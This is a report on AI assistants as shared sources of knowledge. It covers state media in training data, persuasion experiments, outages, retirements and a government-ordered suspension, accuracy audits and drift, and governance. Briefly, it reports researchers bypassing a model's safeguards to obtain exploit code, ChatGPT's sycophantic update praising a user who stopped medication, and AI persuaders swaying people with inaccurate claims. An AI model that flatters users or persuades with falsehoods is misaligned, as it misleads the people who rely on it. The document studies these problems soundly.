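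Publishers can change the mix of sources in web data by withholding their text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state media in English web data, with outlets ranging from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to those under government control. The government-controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the recent increase came from independent outlets blocking the crawlers that collect the data.

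The rise looks smaller as a share of all English pages. State media fell from 0.36% of those pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these figures by the controlled outlets' share shows that controlled media rose from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent public media fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. An outlet that blocks crawlers protects its work from unpaid use but also keeps its reporting out of future models' training data. State media's share is much larger in languages with few web pages. It made up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets.

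Li and colleagues also let four older models search state media before answering questions about disputed territories, such as which country Crimea belongs to. The answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 settings and more often in only 2. Searching Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 settings, which is unsurprising because Wikipedia was also the answer key. The models' answers varied less between languages when the models could search media from all the countries involved instead of just one.

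Companies and political groups outside government also publish material in the hope that models will absorb it.

### How far a conversation can move people

Control over an AI system's answers matters more if those answers change people's minds. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side in its suggestions. These people argued for that side more often, and a survey afterward found that their opinions had also moved toward it.

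The assistant in that experiment only finished people's sentences. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares recent chatbots with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for the position, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

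| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said at points in their earlier conversations. Their improvement after coaching was not statistically significant.

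The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were also hardly more likely to think the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), which is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on users to notice steering.

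In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation has little lasting effect, but people talk to their assistants every week, and nobody has measured what months of slightly slanted answers would do. Because the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade and were paying the participants, the experiments are better evidence of what a provider could achieve than of what any assistant does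 now.

The same persuasive ability can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against the theory with evidence. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted for at least two months. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the researchers rather than the users decided what the AI would argue for.

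### Whether users would leave

One reply to these worries is that competition will prevent abuse, because providers know that users would leave a slanted assistant for a more honest one.

Competition probably restrains crude steering, because rivals have a strong interest in publicizing it. Grok's replies about South Africa were so out of place that users noticed within hours, reporters reproduced them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked them on X before xAI explained them. xAI then published its prompts, which it might not have done without the embarrassment.

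But users will leave a provider over steering only if they notice it. Few people will ask two assistants the same question, let alone compare 1,600 answers, and the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. A provider that wanted to influence people would do better to shift many answers slightly than to change one outrageously, and competition does least to prevent these slight shifts.

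Some users may also prefer slanted answers. Economists have traced part of the bias in newspapers to their readers' preferences, and an assistant that agrees with its users might retain more of them than a neutral one. Competition could then produce several slanted assistants, each popular with people who already share its views. This would prevent one company from deciding what everyone hears, but it would not make the answers more accurate.

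A dissatisfied user also needs an alternative without the same slant. Another company's assistant may well be free of a slant that comes from one company's system prompt, but switching won't help much if the slant comes from state media in text that every company trains on. Waight and colleagues found signs of state media text in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese user who switches to another domestic service is still under the same national rules. An employee whose company has chosen an assistant, or a patient whose hospital uses one, may have no choice.

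## What happens when access fails or is withdrawn

Users can lose access to an assistant even when they are happy with it. The service may break down, or the provider may retire the model or cut off a customer or a whole region. A safety problem or a legal order may also lead to a suspension. Breakdowns usually come without warning and end within hours. Providers usually announce a retirement months ahead, but it is permanent.

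### An outage and a retirement

On 18 November 2025, some people who opened ChatGPT in a browser got only an error page. The problem lasted from about 3:30 to 6:40 a.m. Pacific time, the middle of the working day in Europe. OpenAI traced it to a faulty configuration at an outside networking company. The mobile apps kept working, so people locked out of the website could still use ChatGPT on their phones. The API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models, also kept working, so a business that used it might not have noticed the problem.

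TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave notice on 11 June 2026 that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several of their variants from its API on 11 December. OpenAI does not redirect requests to a newer model, so software that still requests a retired model after that date will get an error. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, stop working the same day.

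Most customers only have to change the model's name in their code and check a few settings, but their bills may change considerably. Suppose a clinic uses GPT-5 mini to sort referral letters, with 100 million tokens of input and 10 million of output each month. At the prices TecAdmin lists, that costs $45 a month. The replacement OpenAI recommends, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $150, while the cheaper GPT-6 Luna would cost $15. The clinic also has to test whether either one sorts as well as the old model did, using letters that staff have already sorted.

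People who use the app may get less warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, some because they had come to think of GPT-4o as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could have been several hundred thousand people.

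### The cutoff that OpenAI called off

Programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor, a coding tool, depended on a contract between OpenAI and the tool's maker. SpaceX, which already owned xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter had broken an earlier contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but said it would not supply new models during that period.

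The cutoff never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family. OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers may use its models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

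Developers who used Cursor could have coped fairly well with losing OpenAI's models. Cursor also offered other companies' models, and an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing capacity for Claude there, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI served only 5% of the tool's customers, though he had good reason to play down the loss. Developers could also have paid OpenAI directly and entered their own access keys. But according to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026), several of Cursor's most convenient features need models supplied through Cursor itself, so a personal key would not have restored them.

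Windsurf, a rival coding tool, had much less time to prepare. In June 2025, Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it, including those employed by Anthropic. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of security partners could use. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

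The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the suspension did very little to protect people, but Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

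The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but few of them could have come to depend on it in three days. The company's other models stayed available, so most users could go back to what they had used the week before.

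Politicians and executives were more alarmed than this suggests. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes officials across Europe who called for the continent to build its own models, and reports a British MP's claim that hospitals had suddenly lost access. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture, said almost nobody had taken the possibility of a US cutoff seriously and companies had no alternative ready. The article also gives an estimate that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers.

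Warner's concern is more convincing as a warning about future orders than as a description of this one. An order that covered every leading American model would leave European customers with much weaker substitutes.

### What outages and bans can measure

Outages and bans sometimes cut off a whole country's access to an AI assistant, which researchers couldn't do themselves. If the timing is unrelated to what users are working on, a sudden change in their work probably comes from losing the tool.

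Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell further for companies that had just released news, when investors would most want help reading it. This is good evidence that some investors traded with ChatGPT's help, but weaker evidence that they needed it, because an investor who delays a trade until ChatGPT returns also reduces trading during the outage.

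Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

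If output was normal for the rest of the ban, Italian programmers lost only 5% or 6% of their work over the four weeks. Judged by the first two days alone, they would have seemed heavily dependent on a four-month-old product. Some had probably regained access to ChatGPT, so the recovery doesn't prove that they could manage without it. But the same researchers' larger study of the ban, described earlier, found that less experienced programmers did better without it.

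A short interruption can make people look more dependent on an AI system in the long run than they are, if they lose a day finding a substitute that would then serve them for years. It can also make them look less dependent than they are, if they postpone the work or still have skills they learned before they had the assistant. In 2023 a clinic could go back to writing its own letters because its staff had been doing so a few months earlier. A clinic whose newer staff have never written one unaided might struggle, and the early outages can't show how much.

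### The arithmetic of a backup

The protection a second service gives depends on what it shares with the first. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If two such services fail independently, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that both services run on the same cloud, which works 99.9% of the time. Let *q* be the chance that a service is down because of its own faults, and *c* the chance that the cloud is down. The user then has neither service with probability

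*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*².

That comes to about 9 hours a year, nearly all of it due to the cloud. The table gives the expected time without any service for several arrangements, with *q* = 0.5% and *c* = 0.1%.

| Arrangement | Time without service per year |
|---|---|
| One service, no shared cloud | 44 hours |
| Two independent services | 13 minutes |
| Two services on the same cloud | 9.0 hours |
| Three services on the same cloud | 8.8 hours |
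| Two independent services, but staff manage to switch only 90% of the time | 4.6 hours |

Adding a third service on the same cloud prevents only 13 minutes of downtime a year, so a customer would gain far more by moving the second one to a different cloud. If staff can't use the backup one time in ten, perhaps because the account has lapsed or nobody has set up the letter templates, the clinic's expected downtime rises from 13 minutes a year to 4.6 hours. That is still about a tenth of the 44 hours expected with a single service.

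Customers may not know what infrastructure their AI suppliers share. News reports traced the November 2025 outage to the networking company Cloudflare and listed Claude among the services affected, so a ChatGPT user who tried to switch to Claude that morning may have found both websites down. Clubic reports that Anthropic is said to pay SpaceX, which owns Grok, $1.25 billion a month to use its data centers. If so, someone who keeps Grok as a backup for Claude may be relying on one company for both.

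Two American services are also subject to the same government. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that while Fable 5 was restricted, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The table covers only ordinary breakdowns. The Fable 5 suspension lasted about 430 hours, roughly the total downtime over ten years of a service with 99.5% uptime.

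### What makes switching hard

A user can open an account with another provider in minutes, but the new assistant won't have the information the old one stored about them. A patient who told her old assistant about her heart tablets may forget to tell the new one. Switching is harder for organizations, because they have written instructions, connected databases and built checks around one model's behavior. Their staff may also have lost the skill to do the work without AI, or never acquired it.

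Data export deals with the first of these problems. ChatGPT lets people download their conversations, and the patient could give another assistant a short summary of her medical history. An organization can keep its instructions, test cases and fine-tuning examples. It can't take a fine-tuned version of GPT-5 to another company, but it can use the same examples to train a replacement. Exported records don't help during a three-hour outage unless another system is ready to use them.

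Open weights protect against retirements and cutoffs. A clinic that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer decides. However, the clinic needs suitable computers and someone to maintain them, and the model may be less capable than the one it replaces. Renting the same model from a hosting company is easier but brings back some dependence, although another host can run an identical copy if the first one fails.

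During the Fable 5 suspension, *Fable 5 ban* (2026) presented open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu as a second source for businesses. A company that had already tested one of these models could have switched quickly. One that started looking on 12 June would have had to choose a model, check its work and reconnect its software, and might have finished only around the time Fable 5 returned.

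Manual fallback is the only one of these remedies that works when every AI system is unavailable. The clinic's staff could write letters without the assistant for one afternoon a month. If the assistant makes them twice as fast, this would reduce the month's output by a little over 1%. It would preserve some of their skill and probably reveal missing templates and forgotten passwords before an emergency does. But the clinic would still work at half speed during a real interruption. After 18 working days it would be nine days behind, so it also needs to decide in advance which letters can wait.

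Many organizations may reasonably decide that such preparations aren't worth the money. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, which Birchall cites, 43% said cost and performance outweighed concerns about national control when they chose where to run AI. A marketing department can wait out most interruptions, and a second system could cost it more than the lost hours, but a hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions can't wait nearly as long.

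### What banks already have to do

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years, because many banks rely on the same few technology suppliers. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. Before they sign a contract for a critical function, they must consider whether it would make them too dependent on one company. They must also have an exit plan for such functions and test their continuity plans at least once a year.

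Contracts for critical functions must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the customer moves. The few days that Windsurf got would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The law also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

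British regulators also make banks set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the longest it can be disrupted before the harm becomes intolerable. A hospital could do the same for each use of AI. It might decide that discharge letters can wait two days but prescription checks only a few minutes, and spend its money on a backup for the checks.

These rules would have helped less with Fable 5. A contract can oblige a supplier to give notice, but a government can still order an immediate suspension. An exit plan also requires an alternative to switch to. A bank can usually move its records from one large cloud to another, but if only one or two companies offer a model good enough for a task, the bank may have to rely on a weaker model or its own staff.

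## How the reliability of AI systems is monitored

The accuracy of an AI system is harder to monitor than its uptime. Checking whether a service responds is easy, but checking whether its answers are correct requires someone to know the right answer, and the system may answer the same question differently on another day.

### What to measure

Sourcing needs to be scored separately from the share of answers that are correct, because an assistant can give a correct answer and link to a page that doesn't support it. A patient who follows such a link to check whether ibuprofen is safe for her can't confirm the answer there.

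Calibration is how well an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an assistant says it is 90% sure of 100 answers, of which 80 are correct, and 60% sure of another 100, of which 65 are correct. The gaps are 10 and 5 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers, which here is 7.5 points. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and says "70% sure" after every answer has an error of zero, but users can't tell which answers to doubt.

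Averages also hide poor results for smaller groups of users. If 90% of questions are in English and an assistant gets 96% of those right but only 70% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 93.4%. Finally, a good score in March is of little use in June if the service has since changed how it answers the same questions, which is called drift.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Providers test new models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These are useful for comparing models, but an answer also depends on the system prompt, search results, stored notes and servers, all of which can change after release while the model stays the same, as Grok's prompt did.

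Correct answers also change over time, so a benchmark can become outdated. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and EBU, reports that when testers asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini in late May 2025 who the pope was, each named Francis, who had died in April. Copilot even gave the date of his death in the same reply. A benchmark written in 2024 would have marked "Francis" as correct. The report also describes a reply about bird flu in which Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

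Benchmarks can also make calibration worse. Many give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that abstains. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that this teaches models to guess.

### Journalists grade the answers

The BBC led that study, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it. It is the main outside audit of how assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen to trick the assistants. A total of 271 journalists scored the 2,709 usable replies without knowing which assistant had written each one.

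The journalists found at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers. The table gives the percentage of each assistant's answers with significant problems. The accuracy column excludes misquotations, which the journalists scored separately.

| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
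| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 13 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 10 |

Gemini did worst overall because of poor sourcing, though it had the fewest factual errors. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it credited a source wrongly or in a way nobody could verify. The test may have contributed to this, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The BBC and EBU suggest that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without citing it. Few people phrase questions that way, so its rate of sourcing problems could be lower in ordinary use. Without Gemini, the overall figure falls from 45% to about 34%.

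The subject also made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The share of answers with a significant problem also varied between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster scored only about 120 answers, but if the true rate were 45% everywhere, most broadcasters' results would fall between 36% and 54%. Some of the variation is therefore not due to chance. It may come from stricter journalists or from weaker answers in some languages, and the study was not designed to separate the two.

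The graders worked for organizations that compete with assistants for readers and want more control over how assistants use their work. Their judgments of borderline cases therefore call for some caution, but this conflict of interest can't explain a clear factual error like the one about the dead pope.

### Whether the error rate has fallen

The BBC had run a smaller study of its own on answers from December 2024. In the BBC's sample, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% (of 362 answers) in that first round to 37% (of 237) in the second. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 22 points, treating the answers as independent). The drop in accuracy problems alone, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance.

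The first round mostly used paid versions of the assistants and the second used free ones, which should have made the second round look worse. But the broadcasters had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It called for enforceable accountability from AI companies in July 2026, but Advanced Television's coverage, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still relied on the October 2025 figures. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes the closest thing to a follow-up, a replication that a Polish readership research body presented in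 January 2026. Its results were close to those from other countries.

A study in one more country can't show whether the rate has changed in the original 18. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o during the audit, and OpenAI has replaced that model several times since. The 45% figure is good evidence of how assistants performed in mid-2025, but weak evidence about any assistant in use today.

### False claims, and what counts as a failure

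NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is a more recent test of a narrower problem. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to write 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, but still challenged the stories more than half the time.

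NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge the false story at all. Chatbots did better than ordinary search engines on this measure, and AI summaries did worse. The comparison is useful because a user who stops trusting her chatbot will probably go back to a search engine.

According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, ten chatbots audited by NewsGuard repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, about double the previous year's rate. Over the same year, their refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero. If all the remaining replies debunked the false claims, the share of correct replies also rose, from about half to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false replies rose from about a quarter to about a third. Whether the chatbots got worse overall depends on how much more harm a wrong answer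 does than no answer.

The 2025 and 2026 tests used different questions and didn't cover the same set of products, so the rise from 65% to 75% may not mean that chatbots improved. With only 30 questions, the result for a single chatbot that debunks 75% of false stories also has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

Different tests rank the assistants differently. Perplexity had the fewest problems in the broadcasters' audit and came first when the British consumer group Which? scored AI tools on everyday questions, but it was second worst in NewsGuard's audit. Gemini was worst in the broadcasters' audit and second best in NewsGuard's. A single reliability score would hide such differences, since an assistant that is good at explaining flight refunds may still be prone to repeating propaganda.

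### Drift

The first well-known study of drift was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou released in July 2023. They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

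Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, soon pointed out that every number in the first test was prime, so a model that answered "prime" every time would have scored 100%. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was doing much arithmetic. Many of the June programs failed only because the model had added formatting marks around the code, and the test didn't check whether the code itself was correct.

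Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers. With these included, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, a large drop but far smaller than the original one. The critics were right that the study had measured a change in behavior and that readers had mistaken it for a loss of ability. But the distinction may not matter much to someone who depends on the service. A company that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have found in June that this no longer worked.

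Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tried to track such changes more systematically in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the replies to 22 of the questions by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a few cases, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

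### Two failures that providers disclosed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In one widely shared reply, ChatGPT congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. Users posted many such replies on social media over the weekend. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday the 27th and began restoring the old version on Monday the 28th.

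In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had released a model update because its usual evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it, even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the model's sycophancy.

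Anthropic took much longer to find some less visible faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. The first began on 5 August, when the company's software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic began fixing the bugs in early September, about a month after the first one appeared.

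Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual ones. Its evaluations missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could look at. The bugs overlapped and affected users unevenly, so some had serious problems while others noticed none.

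Users noticed both failures before the provider confirmed them. Both were easy to spot, since anyone can recognize absurd praise and a programmer quickly finds out when code doesn't run. Users would probably not have complained about a slight increase in wrong answers about drug interactions.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a monitor wants to know whether an update has lowered an assistant's accuracy from *p*₁ to *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

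*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions for each version. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. Because the size of the fall is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the work.

| Fall in accuracy | Questions per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,200 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,200 |

A fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% is worth detecting because it means 40% more wrong answers, but a monitor would have to score 4,400 answers to detect it. The journalists in the broadcasters' audit scored about 11 answers each, and at that rate the work would take about 390 journalists. Checking for the same fall in each of 14 languages would take about 31,000 questions per version of the model. An AI grader is far cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

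Monitors need fewer questions to detect a drop in an assistant's accuracy after an update if they ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one. If the update makes 3% of the answers wrong and corrects 1%, they need only about 780 questions to detect the net drop of 2 percentage points. The reduction is smaller if the assistant often changes its answers even without an update.

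Unannounced updates make changes in reliability harder to detect because the monitor doesn't know when the system changed. It can run a comparison every day, but at the 5% significance level this will raise a false alarm about once every 20 days, and a stricter level requires more questions. Providers also often release an update to some users first. If half of users have an update that causes a two-point fall, the average falls by only one point, which takes 8,200 questions to detect instead of 2,200.

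The first Claude bug would have been almost impossible to find this way. If the misdirected 0.8% of requests had been answered correctly 85% of the time instead of 95%, average accuracy would have fallen by 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that drop takes about 1.2 million questions per version. Anthropic could have found the bug far more easily by checking where its requests were going, which no outsider could see.

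Personalization also makes monitoring harder. Monitors usually test with new accounts, but a regular user's assistant may have months of notes about her and receive questions in her own style. Wording alone can affect the answers. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, tested models on questions about government services and found that answer quality varied enormously, and that giving the models examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate. Monitors can therefore learn how an assistant treats a typical stranger but not much about what it tells a particular patient about her heart tablets.

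### Who can do the checking

AI providers can monitor reliability best, since they know when they changed a system and can inspect their own servers. They are also the least free to be candid, because a published fall in accuracy helps their competitors. The BBC and EBU asked them to publish results regularly by language and market. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for explaining their failures in detail, but they did so after users had complained in public.

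Users are numerous and fast, but most don't check the answers AI systems give them. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). In a Reuters Institute survey of 18,921 people in nine countries in August and September 2026, 72% of those who used AI for news said they trusted its answers (ECO, *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias*, 2026). Some of that trust is probably deserved, but it makes these users poor monitors of reliability.

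Newsrooms, charities and consumer groups know their subjects and don't depend on the providers for approval. According to its press release, Which? found that Copilot wrongly said passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is delayed or canceled. But such groups have the resources to ask only a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and they see only the answers. In August 2026 Full Fact wrote that it was building its benchmark because no independent public-interest body was evaluating these services systematically.

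Professional auditors could do this on a larger scale, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Pollution audits provide good evidence of this problem and a way to reduce it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely than conventional ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The same arrangement would suit AI, though a chatbot's answers are harder to recheck than pollution readings because the chatbot may have changed since the audit.

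Embedded evaluators work inside a company but belong to an outside organization. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator with access to server records might have found the misdirected Claude requests within days.

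Full Fact and the head of Microsoft AI agree that auditors need access to AI companies' systems but disagree about embedding them in the companies, which Full Fact opposes. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since both want outsiders to have access. It matters more whether the company can remove an evaluator who finds something embarrassing, and whether the evaluator can publish without the company's permission. If the company controls both removal and publication, an embedded evaluator is not much more independent than an employee.

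Regulators can demand records that nobody else can, but few of them oversee how accurate AI systems are in everyday use. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, said at the launch of the Open Data Institute's study that UK regulation is based on principles instead of detailed rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

California's law is more specific, but it addresses catastrophic risks rather than everyday errors. Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish how they assess these risks, including how they use outside evaluators, though as signed it did not require an independent audit. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.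 The September pledges have a similar limit, since they came out of an argument about how fast companies should build more powerful systems. An evaluator checking whether a model could help make a weapon has no particular reason to ask it about flight refunds or ibuprofen, so a model could pass every such check and still give a million people an out-of-date tax allowance.

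## Who should govern shared AI knowledge systems

Suppose an audit finds that an assistant wrongly tells people with heart disease that ibuprofen is safe to take with their tablets. Somebody needs the power to correct that answer for everyone who asks. Whoever has that power could also use it to recommend a sponsor's painkiller or hide a health ministry's mistake, and patients would get an equally fluent reply in each case.

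Taking the power away from everyone would leave the error in place, so the practical question is who should hold it and on what terms. Four tests help to compare the options:

- Competence: can the people in charge tell which answers are wrong and fix them quickly?
- Accountability to those affected: can people who rely on the answers get a decision explained and reversed?
- Resistance to capture: how hard would it be for a company, government or faction to take over the power for its own ends?
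- Room for disagreement: can people who reject an answer find the alternatives and publish their own?

The tests conflict. A small team of experts may correct a wrong dose within an hour, but a small team is easier for an outsider to take over than a large, quarrelsome community.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What a dissatisfied user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' own published rules | The company | Complain in public or leave |
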